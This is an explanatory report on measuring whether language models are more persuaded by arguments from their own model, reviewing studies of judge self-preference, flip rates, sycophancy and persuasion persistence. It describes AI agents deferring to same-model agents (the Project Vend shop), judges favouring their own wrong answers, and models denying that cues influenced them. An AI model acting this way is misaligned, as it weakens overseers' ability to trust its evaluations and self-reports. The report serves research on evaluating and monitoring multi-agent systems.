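# Measuring whether a language model is more persuaded by arguments its own model wrote

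## What the question is, and what else could explain the answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer set by training it on a very large amount of text. One set of weights can run in thousands of conversations at once. Developers also build agents, which are models connected to tools such as email and web browsers and allowed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents now send each other messages, and the sender and the reader often run on the same weights.

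The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a small example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an agent named Claudius sell food, drinks and novelty items to its staff. It then installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Both ran on the same model. Claudius repeatedly asked Cash to approve lenient treatment for customers. Cash refused over a hundred of these requests and approved about eight times as many.

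Cash may have agreed so often because the requests came from its own model and were worded much as Cash would have worded them. Anthropic suspects instead that training had made the models so eager to help that they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. In that case, a request from a competitor's model or a person would have worked just as well. The shop can't show which explanation is right, because nobody sent Cash the same requests from a different author. In a case like this, the question is whether an equally good argument from another model or a person would have persuaded the reader less.

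In this report, the reader is the model that sees an argument and may change its answer, and the author is the model or person that wrote the argument. A copy is another instance of the same model in a separate conversation, so it has the reader's weights but has not seen what the reader has seen that day. A model family is a group of models from one developer and lineage, such as the small and large versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In the shop, Cash was the reader and Claudius was the author.

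The comparison is easier to run on models than on people. An experimenter can open a fresh conversation and change only the argument, whereas a person would remember the first one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) did nearly this with seven models in *Who Flips?*. They asked a model, the reader, a multiple-choice question and, if it answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Either the reader's own model or another model wrote the argument, and in one version a note told the reader that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that a reader abandons.

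Comparing two flip rates does not answer the question, because some authors argue better than others and some readers change their answers in response to almost any argument. One small model in that experiment abandoned 97% of its correct answers. The quantity to estimate is the own-model premium, which is the extra effect of text by the reader's own model after allowing for how persuasive each author is and how easily each reader changes its answer.

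### Where the question comes from

Researchers came to this question by using language models as graders. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers ask models, called judges, to rate other models' answers, both to rank systems and to choose examples for further training. People who ran these gradings noticed that judges tended to give high marks to their own text, a tendency now called self-preference.

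The best-known attempt to explain why models favor their own text is by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarize the articles too. They then showed each model its own summary paired with one from another source. In one condition they asked which summary was better, and in the other they asked which one the model had written, to test self-recognition. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 meant no preference. They averaged the scores over both orders of each pair because the order often affected the choice. When the two summaries changed places, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and GPT-4 25%.

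All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when these were compared with human-written ones. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could identify its own only when the alternative was written by a human.

To test whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, giving the finished models extra training on a narrow task. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models passed 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries. Other versions were trained on irrelevant tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, or answering at random. Across all versions, self-preference rose with self-recognition roughly in a straight line, and the versions with irrelevant training fell on the same line. The link also held for individual pairs of summaries, with Kendall's tau between 0.37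 and 0.82, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

The fine-tuning taught a model to pick its own summary from a pair, and the preference test then asked it to pick one summary from a pair. The model might therefore have kept picking its own out of habit, whatever the question, and training on length or vowels would not reveal this. Panickssery and his co-authors say that the correlation does not prove causation, and that they had no independent measure of which summary was better.

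Differences in quality cannot fully explain why judges prefer their own summaries. If two judges agree about the quality of each other's summaries, the scores they give their own should add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summary 0.6 against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.4. In the data, such pairs added up to more than 1, so on some articles each judge preferred its own summary. A preference for familiar wording could produce this result even if the judges don't recognize their own summaries.

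*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later compared each judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for equally inferior answers by other models. With this control, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed none on the news summaries.

Judging also differs from being persuaded, because a persuaded reader gives up an earlier answer, while a judge choosing between two summaries has none. Self-preference in judges is a reason to look for an own-model premium in readers, but we can't infer the size of the premium from the size of the self-preference.

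### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose an AI purchasing agent picks the cheaper of two suppliers, then reads a paragraph in favour of the more expensive one. It switches in 30% of trials when its own model wrote the paragraph and in 24% when another company's model wrote it. At least five things could produce this gap of 6 percentage points, and each needs its own control.

The reader's own model may write better arguments. Giving both sets of paragraphs to readers from several other developers would test this. If those readers also switch 6 points more often for the own model's set, that model is better at arguing and the premium is zero.

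A model may be more persuaded by its own arguments because their wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and text by the same model tends to score high on this measure. Judges tend to favour such text, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that this accounted for much of the preference it measured. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that taste could produce the same preference, since a model may write in a certain style for the same reason it rates that style as good. The control here is to have a third model reword both paragraphs, keeping every point, and see whether the gap closes.

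A copy's argument may also say what the reader was already inclined to believe, because copies of a model make the same choices more often than people do. In one trial in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. The resemblance also appears when models write no prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and a simple classifier could identify the model from its picks half the time, against 10% by guessing. So a copy arguing for the more expensive supplier may raise delivery times because they were already the reader's main doubt about the cheaper one, and rewording the argument would not remove this overlap. Controlling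 for it means recording how often the reader picks the more expensive supplier before it sees any argument, and giving both authors the same list of reasons to write up.

An argument that repeats what a model has already weighed should persuade it less, because it adds no new information, but models don't reliably respond that way. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while each agent also had facts of its own that counted against that option. Groups running most of the Claude models tested voted for the right option in 17% to 36% of runs, though a single agent given all the facts nearly always chose it. Only groups running the strongest model did well, choosing it in about 85% of runs.

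The reader might also recognize the paragraph as its own model's work and give it extra weight for that reason. This can be tested by asking the reader in a separate conversation who wrote each paragraph, then checking whether the gap is larger for the ones it correctly attributes to itself. This explanation looks less likely than it did in 2024, because most models did little better than chance at picking out their own text in the tests reported in *Know Thyself?* (2025) and *Style, Not Self* (2026).

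Last, the reader may see a label identifying the author, such as a line above the message stating that another instance of the same model sent it. The control is an attribution swap, which changes the stated author and leaves the text alone. When Chae's team did this with judges, the label alone shifted the scores. In a working system, a label often also indicates rank. Cash was Claudius's superior, so Claudius had a reason to follow Cash's messages whichever model wrote them. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, a Claude that directs other Claudes acts as their operator or user, and they normally follow its instructions. What they send back to it is information and carries no authority. An experiment on persuasion should therefore present the author as a peer, so that it doesn't partly measure obedience.

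Rewording the paragraph weakens both familiarity and recognition. If the gap then closes, the experimenter still needs the separate question about authorship to tell which of the two caused it.

### Which models count as the same

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows when author and reader are the same model, which product names don't reliably show. Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 partway through its shop experiment. The two versions share a brand but have different weights, so an argument written by the older one is not the newer one's own. Some services also offer a model under a name that always points to the current version, so the model that writes arguments in March may differ from the one that reads them in May. Requesting the same dated version for both author and reader avoids these mismatches.

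A fine-tuned model should also be treated as a different reader. In the 2024 summary experiments, training on a few hundred articles raised GPT-3.5's self-recognition from weak to over 90%, so results from the two versions should not be pooled. Compression seems to matter less. Many experimenters store a model's weights at reduced precision to save memory, but when Awuni and colleagues repeated their judging at higher precision, the average preference they measured changed only from 6.7 to 6.6 points.

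The system prompt is easier to overlook. These instructions, which an operator places ahead of the conversation, can change what a model treats as itself while the weights stay fixed. Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to write one of the names after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A score of 0.5 meant no preference. On the public website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for its own name over Gemini and 0.90 over Claude. Through the API, which most experiments use and which came without OpenAI's usual system prompt, it scored 0.53 and 0.51. Adding one line saying it was ChatGPT brought the scores back to 0.94 and 0.91. A line saying it was the rival lowered them below 0.01, meaning it attached the rival's name to nearly all the pleasant words.

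Those results concern names, and a preference for a name may not carry over to arguments. They still matter for any study that labels who wrote an argument, because a reader with no system prompt may not consistently identify itself as the same model. Such a reader may not take "GPT-4o wrote this" as a statement about itself. "You wrote this" probably avoids the problem. The safest course is to give the reader the same system prompt in every condition and publish it in full.

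Model families also complicate the choice of the "other" author. Awuni's team studied judges that saw text from their own family and from other families, but never their own, and found that a family's text got between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from its own family's judge than from the rest. If this lift carries over to persuasion, comparing a Qwen reader's response to its own arguments with its response to a sibling's will understate how much more its own arguments persuade it, because the sibling's arguments get some of the same lift. The other author should therefore come from a different developer. One member of a family also cannot stand in for another as a reader. When Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged three sizes of Qwen3.5 with unlabelled arguments that each had written itself, the smallest abandoned 64% of its correct answers, the middle one 39% and the largest 17.5%.

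The philosophical literature offers several answers to what a model's "I" refers to. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, cites six coherent candidates from work by Douglas and colleagues, among them the weights, the single running instance, the lineage and the character. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a similar list, which includes the whole model family taken as one self. An experimenter can leave this question open and, to measure a premium, treat author and reader as the same model if they run on the same version of the weights with no further training in between. The experimenter records the system prompt of each as a separate condition.

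## Choosing what to measure

After choosing the author and the reader, the experimenter has to decide what counts as persuasion. Most published numbers on how models respond to their own text come from models acting as judges, so they measure preference. An own-model premium concerns persuasion, here meaning whether a paragraph makes the purchasing agent drop the supplier it has already picked.

Debate win rates and pairwise comparisons of arguments can give different results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four models leaned towards on 145 questions with no agreed answer, then had the models debate those questions in front of a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models won more often when they argued for the side they leaned towards. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the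 same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the one that went against that model's own view. Using different judges may explain some of the disagreement.

### The same argument in conversation and side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) varied only how the same argument was presented to a model. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge, and had several models answer them with reasoning. For each of eight models, they then selected questions that another model had answered differently, aiming for a set on which the first model was right about half the time. In the conversation test, the user's next message gave the other model's full reasoning, and the first model then gave a final answer. In the side-by-side test, the first model saw the question, its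 own answer and the other model's answer in a single prompt and chose the answer it judged more accurate.

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation than when they compared the answers side by side. GPT-4.1 did so in 36.2% of cases in conversation and 26.5% side by side, and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.0% and 56.5%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, adopting the rival answer less often in conversation (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). Even side by side, models gave up a correct first answer about 31% of the time on average, compared with 45% in conversation.

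The two tests differ in ways that matter for an own-model premium. One of the two answers in the side-by-side prompt was the model's own, so any self-preference would have helped it keep that answer. The conversation added a user who disagreed, and models tend to defer to users. A message that the answer should be C, with no reasoning, persuaded the models 84.5% of the time, while the full reasoning persuaded them 56.1% of the time. A conversational test therefore measures deference as well as persuasion. An experimenter who uses a conversation can introduce every author's argument with the same sentence, so that deference adds about the same amount to each result.

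### Six outcomes

For pairwise choice, the judge sees both texts in both orders and the score is an average:

score = (share choosing own text when it comes first + share choosing own text when it comes second) / 2

If the purchasing agent prefers its own model's paragraph 70% of the time when it comes first and 46% when it comes second, its score averages 58%, a mild self-preference. This score is easy to collect but doesn't measure whether the agent would change suppliers.

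Asking a model to decide a case after reading an argument for each side seems closer to measuring persuasion, but it can make an easily persuaded model look resistant. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model configurations court cases on which the real appeal judges had split, with one argument for each party, and measured how far each argument writer's win rate was from 50%. The win rates were closest to 50% when GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning decided the cases, so it looked the hardest to persuade. But when it saw only one argument, against the verdict it had reached by itself, it reversed that verdict in 82% of trials. Suttle and Lillis think such small models can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so they choose more or less at random between two opposing arguments.

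Ratings come in two kinds. A score for how convincing a paragraph is measures preference again. A score for the reader's own agreement, taken before and after the paragraph, measures persuasion:

movement = direction × (rating after − rating before)

Direction is +1 if the argument is for a higher rating and −1 if it is for a lower one. If a reader rates the expensive supplier 30 out of 100, then 45 after reading a paragraph in its favour, the reader has moved +15. Ratings pick up partial changes, and they can rank readers differently from a yes-or-no question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had models debate each other about moral and safety questions. DeepSeek V3.1 changed sides on 44.4% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%, but on a 0-to-100 scale DeepSeek moved 18.0 points and Claude 19.1.

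If a study skips the "before" measurement and only asks the reader whether an argument would change a mind, the wording of the question can affect the result even when the arguments are the same. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models this kind of question about posts from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. When the models played the poster, they agreed with the real posters only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All eight reported fewer changes of mind when they judged as outside observers.

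The flip rate, which the previous section introduced, is

flip rate = correct answers abandoned after the argument / correct answers at the start

Suppose a reader gets 160 of 200 questions right, then abandons 40 of those answers after reading arguments for wrong ones. Its flip rate is 25%. If 10 of the 40 went to an option that nobody had argued for, counting only the other 30 as persuaded lowers the rate to 19%. Nikeghbal and colleagues would count all 40, while Kim and Khashabi would count only moves to the rival's answer, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Models sometimes refuse to argue for a wrong option, and Nikeghbal's team drops those questions. A comparison of two authors should use only the questions on which both wrote an argument.

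A reader can lose confidence without changing its answer, and the flip rate misses this. The shift in probability catches it:

shift = probability of the argued answer after the argument − probability before

If the purchasing agent's probability of choosing the expensive supplier rises from 20% before the paragraph to 38% after it, the shift is +18 points, even though the agent still buys from the cheaper one. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives this shift as the simplest case of a more general score, which measures how much closer the argument brings the reader's whole spread of answers to the target. On a scale from 0 to 9, a reader that moves from 3 to 7 when the argument's target is 9 scores 0 on the simple version, because it never reaches 9. It scores 0.44 on the general version, because it moved four of the scale's nine steps closer.

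It also helps to record how much probability the model's original answer loses. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, showed eight models arguments for other positions on a seven-point scale of moral judgments. When the argued position was four or more steps from the model's own, the model gave it almost no probability, but its original answer still lost probability. Some developers don't provide access to these probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wang and Koch had to estimate them by asking each question 20 times, so the estimates could only change in steps of 5 percentage points.

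An argument can also push a reader the wrong way, which researchers call backfire. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, define it with log-odds, the logarithm of the number of choices for an option divided by the number against:

steering = log-odds of the argued option with the argument − log-odds without it

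A negative value is a backfire. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the logarithm defined when an option was never chosen. If the agent picks the expensive supplier in 40 of 100 trials without the paragraph and in 30 of 100 with it, the steering is ln(30.5/70.5) − ln(40.5/60.5), or about −0.44. The tests used cues, most of them a single sentence long, rather than full arguments. Among statistically significant effects, 17.7% backfired when models chose which group of people to save, 10.5% on a test of social bias and 0.2% on everyday dilemmas. On the first two tasks, about three quarters of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires, compared with almost none for DeepSeek. A flip rate can't show backfires, since it counts a reader that becomes surer of its answer the same as one that ignored the argument. An average shift can also hide them if the reader moves 10 points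 towards the argument on half the questions and 10 points away on the rest.

Blandfort's team also asked the models afterwards whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. So a reader's own account of why it chose an answer can't replace the measurement.

Persistence is whether a change lasts once the conversation moves on:

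persistence = trials in which the reader changes its answer and still holds the new one later / all trials

If 40 of 100 trials produce a change and 30 of those changes last through several unrelated questions, persistence is 30%. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked models for their stance on a controversial claim, argued against it, asked again, and asked once more after eight unrelated exchanges. With GPT-4.1 nano, an appeal to authority produced a lasting change in 69% of trials, and another 21% changed and then reverted. But 52% of trials ended in a lasting change with no persuasion tactic, and for Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 87%, higher than with any of the five tactics. Without the no-tactic control, most of these changes would have looked like persuasion.

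### Whether a new opinion changes what the agent does

Jeong and colleagues then tested whether persuading a model on one topic affects its later work on another. Before the task, an agent running on GPT-4.1 nano received no text, a neutral text, or an argument against its stance on an unrelated issue such as online privacy. After either text, it had to commit to a position in its own words. It then solved hard programming problems or researched a topic on the web.

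Agents that had read the argument spent 56% longer on web research than agents that had read the neutral text (96 seconds against 61), visited 16% more sites, and finished coding in about half the time (25 seconds against 51). Jeong's team interprets these differences as a trace of the persuasion. That interpretation is doubtful, because agents given no text took 83 seconds on research and 21 on coding, which is closer to the argument group than to the neutral group. The neutral text may have changed the behaviour instead. Agents that changed their stance also worked much like those that kept it, and settings that produced more lasting changes of stance did not reliably produce bigger changes in behaviour. When the researchers instead wrote a belief into the prompt just before the task, agents given the belief ran fewer searches than agents given the opposite view (3.2 against 4.4), so a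 stated belief can affect behaviour, at least when it is that recent.

The tasks were unrelated to the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether an agent persuaded to prefer the expensive supplier would then order from it. Geng and colleagues came closer by giving models tasks in which each available tool matched one side of an issue, and recording which tool the model used before and after a debate. GPT-5 changed its stated view on 54.7% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%, yet their behaviour shifted almost equally, by 40.6% and 40.0%. Measuring only stated views would have made GPT-5 look about twice as easy to persuade. If the concern is agents influencing each other, the main outcome should be the action, such as the purchase order, with the stated opinion also recorded.

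### Floors, ceilings and fair comparisons

A reader that almost always gives in, or almost never does, can't show a difference between authors. The Llama model that abandoned 97% of its correct answers leaves only 3 points of room, so a premium of 6 points could not be measured. At the other end, Qwen 3.7 Max did not move at all towards the argued answer on Wang and Koch's factual questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, had the same problem when they told Gemma 3 12B what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. Gemma changed its answer nearly every time the advice was highly accurate, so they studied the effect of confidence only with advice of 50% to 70% accuracy.

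When the advice was 60% accurate and Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 0.92, but its switching rate fell sharply towards zero above that. A reader will therefore almost never switch on questions it is very sure about. A pilot with another model's arguments can find questions on which the reader switches in roughly 20% to 80% of trials. The pilot data should stay out of the main analysis, because switching rates for questions picked for their results tend to move back towards the average when the questions are rerun.

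Percentage points also become hard to compare near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 56% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both 6 points, but the first is 0.24 in log-odds and the second is 0.98. Reporting both units shows whether a premium depends on the choice of unit.

Showing the reader its own first answer can make it less or more likely to change its mind. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its mind in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Suttle and Lillis found the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reversed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument and in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier decision. They attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Either setup can work if it is the same for every author's arguments. Showing the answer is closer to how agents work, since an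 agent can normally see its own earlier messages.

Arguments for wrong answers show how easily a reader can be misled, and arguments for right answers show how well it learns. Kim and Khashabi combine the two in a correction rate, the share of wrong answers the reader fixes minus the share of right answers it abandons. The bare assertion that won 84.5% of the time had a correction rate of 17.1 points, while the side-by-side comparison, which changed only 43.6% of answers, reached 24.6. If a reader accepted arguments for wrong answers 30% of the time when its own model wrote them and 24% otherwise, and arguments for right answers 70% and 64% of the time, its premium would be 6 points, but its correction rate would be 40 whoever wrote the arguments. It would be more easily persuaded by its own model but no worse at telling good arguments from bad. If the premium appeared only for wrong answers,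 the correction rate for its own model's arguments would fall to 34.

Many decisions, such as choosing a supplier, have no known correct answer, and results from quiz questions may not carry over to them. On moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch's models followed arguments for positions close to their own and resisted arguments for distant ones, but three of the four models they retested on factual questions showed no reliable effect of distance.

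Every design needs to balance order. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides of a case, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. In a pairwise test, each text should come first half the time. In a persuasion test, the argument always follows the reader's first answer, so the experimenter should swap the answer options and their letters instead. Every reader also needs trials in which the experimenter asks the question twice with no argument in between. When Blandfort and colleagues reran their unprompted baselines, the choice rates drifted by 1.1 to 2.5 points, which would be a large part of a premium of only a few points.

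## Making the arguments equally good

The purchasing agent's gap of 6 points may exist only because its own model writes better paragraphs. To rule this out, the experimenter has to keep the quality of the paragraphs equal, or measure the difference in quality and subtract it. Researchers have tried five ways of doing this, mostly in studies of how judges choose between texts rather than how readers change their minds. The methods carry over to persuasion, but each leaves some difference in quality uncontrolled.

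### Tasks with checkable answers

An answer key removes any argument about which text is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks to eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model then judged its own answers, in both orders, against those of the same seven opponents. The key separates deserved self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right, from the harmful kind:

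harmful rate = times the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one / times its own answer is wrong and the other is right

When strong models preferred their own answer, it was usually the correct one. In maths, when only one of two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B picked its own, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. In both subjects, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

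The 86% doesn't show that the model prefers an answer because it wrote it. A model that gets a sum wrong probably also judges the wrong result to be correct, and might vote for the same mistake whoever had made it. To test this, the experimenter has to show the judge another model's wrong answer, which Roytburg's team later did.

With an answer key, we can also grade only what the key covers. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used instructions that a program can check, such as "respond in all capital letters". They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, one edit that the program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking anything else it checked. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another developer made the same decision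 in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −12.9 to +2.7. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, so an effect of 6 points could have gone unnoticed. The comparison models also differed in strictness, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6%, compared with 13.7% to 17.5% for the models judging edits to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault point out that having every other model judge every draft would fix this. Their design also differs from the case of two copies, because the model that wrote the draft could see that it had written it, and a copy could not.

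In 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected a good edit, the stated reason was that the edit was inadequate or spoiled something else, such as the rhyme scheme of a limerick. So two texts can pass the same check and still differ in quality. In a persuasion study, asking both authors to argue for the same wrong option makes their conclusions equally false, but one author may still write a better argument.

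### An outside panel as the standard

Without a key, an experimenter can ask other judges what a text is worth. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online medical platform. Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered all of them. Each model then ranked the eight unlabelled answers to every question from best to worst. For each answer,

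bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is +1. The average bias was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, with biases ranging from +0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria from the prompt barely changed the average (+1.26 on a sample of 100 questions). The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

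Simpler measures gave different results for the same judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges usually ranked them first too, so its bias was only +0.97. Qwen3.5 122B ranked its own above 30.2% and still had a bias of +0.73, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Unlike ranks, scores depend on how strict a judge is with every model's answers.

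Whenever a judge ranks its own answers higher than the panel does, the formula counts the difference as self-preference, but it can have other causes. A judge that ranks at random will place its own weak answers near the middle of the list, above where the panel puts them. This may explain some of the bias of the two Qwen judges, whose answers came last. It can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, since the panel already placed Sol's answers near the middle. But Sol may rank a certain kind of answer higher than the panel does, and also write that kind. Checking whether Sol ranks other models' answers of that kind higher than the panel does would test this. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known whether Sol's ranking or the panel's is closer to clinical opinion.

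Adding models to the panel helps less than one would expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of model responses in seven languages and compared twelve judges with them. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with the human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.46 against 0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

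Using people as the standard avoids this problem, and the bias still appeared. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. On average the effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). Persuasiveness is a matter of taste, as naturalness is, so model judges are probably a poor way to measure the quality of arguments. The human standard was limited, though, because one annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed it, so we can't tell from the data how often two people would have disagreed.

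### Pairs matched on blind scores

Instead of correcting for quality afterwards, an experimenter can compare only texts that outside judges scored the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had twenty models answer 100 everyday requests. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer and equal pairs that didn't, always in both orders:

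bias = share of equal pairs in which it picks its own answer in both orders − share of other equal pairs in which it picks a pre-chosen answer in both orders

The second term corrects for judges that change their choice when the order changes. Such a judge rarely picks any answer twice, so without the correction it would look biased against itself.

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Two versions of one model could differ as much as models from different companies. For example, DeepSeek's V3 from March 2025 had a bias of +0.024 and its V3.2 had +0.226. A premium measured on one version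 is therefore a poor guide to the next.

Yang's team also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the twenty models got fewer than 80% right. Llama 3.2 3B, which had almost zero bias, got 51%, so it looked impartial only because it was guessing.

The matching has weaknesses. The two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard pairs. The main findings still held with stricter and looser tolerances.

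Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues also argue that it does. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long ones will pick its own more often. In the baseline pairs, the pre-chosen answer is the shorter one about half the time, so the preference cancels out there but remains in the first term.

Matching arguments on noisy scores favors the stronger author. Suppose the agent's own model writes better paragraphs on average. If one of them gets the same score as a rival's, the judges have probably underrated it or overrated the rival's. New readers, including the agent, will tend to find the own model's paragraph more convincing, and the experimenter will mistake this for the agent favoring its own model's writing. Scoring the matched pairs again with new judges would show how large this error is.

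### Another model's wrong answer

Chen's 86% left open the possibility that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error. Roytburg's team controlled for this by keeping the question and the competing answer the same and replacing only the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Let *vote(A, B)* be the probability that the judge picks A over B, averaged over both orders.

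Roytburg and colleagues first define a judge's bias as its average vote for its own answers minus the share of questions on which its own answer really is better. This splits into two parts:

bias = (share of questions it lost × its vote for itself on those) − (share it won × its vote against itself on those)

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60% of questions. It votes for itself with probability 0.9 on those and 0.4 on the rest. Its bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.10. The second part hides some of the first, so a judge that gives itself a lot of undeserved credit can still have a small bias if it also undervalues its good answers. Only the first part involves preferring a worse answer, so the control applies to the questions the judge lost:

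difference = vote(own wrong answer, competing answer) − vote(another model's wrong answer, same competing answer)

If several other models also got the question wrong, the second term is the average vote for their wrong answers. The estimate of self-preference is the mean difference over all such questions. The paired t-statistic is this mean divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%, and the mean difference was 20.0 points. Its average vote for other models' wrong answers was therefore about 34%, and only the 20-point difference can count as self-preference.

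The team applied this control to four earlier experiments with 16 models and nine sets of questions. On average over 37,448 evaluation pairs, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%. The paper's abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remained, but the main text and conclusion are clear that this is the share removed. In about half of the experiments, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

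That average covers very different judges. The bias survived best in the larger Qwen2.5 models:

| Judge | Maths | Factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1 → −1.5 | 53.9 → +2.8 | 50.1 → −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1 → +12.4 | 67.6 → +17.1 | 15.3 → +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 → +20.0 | 62.0 → +19.3 | 25.8 → +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → +23.3 | 38.7 → +9.0 |

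The first number in each cell is the vote for the judge's own wrong answers, in per cent, and the second is what remains after the control, in points. For the smallest Qwen, the first number was high and the second was close to zero. For the largest, the second was between 31% and 40% of the first. The large models' figures rest on few cases because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5 72B got only 20 maths problems and 50 factual questions wrong.

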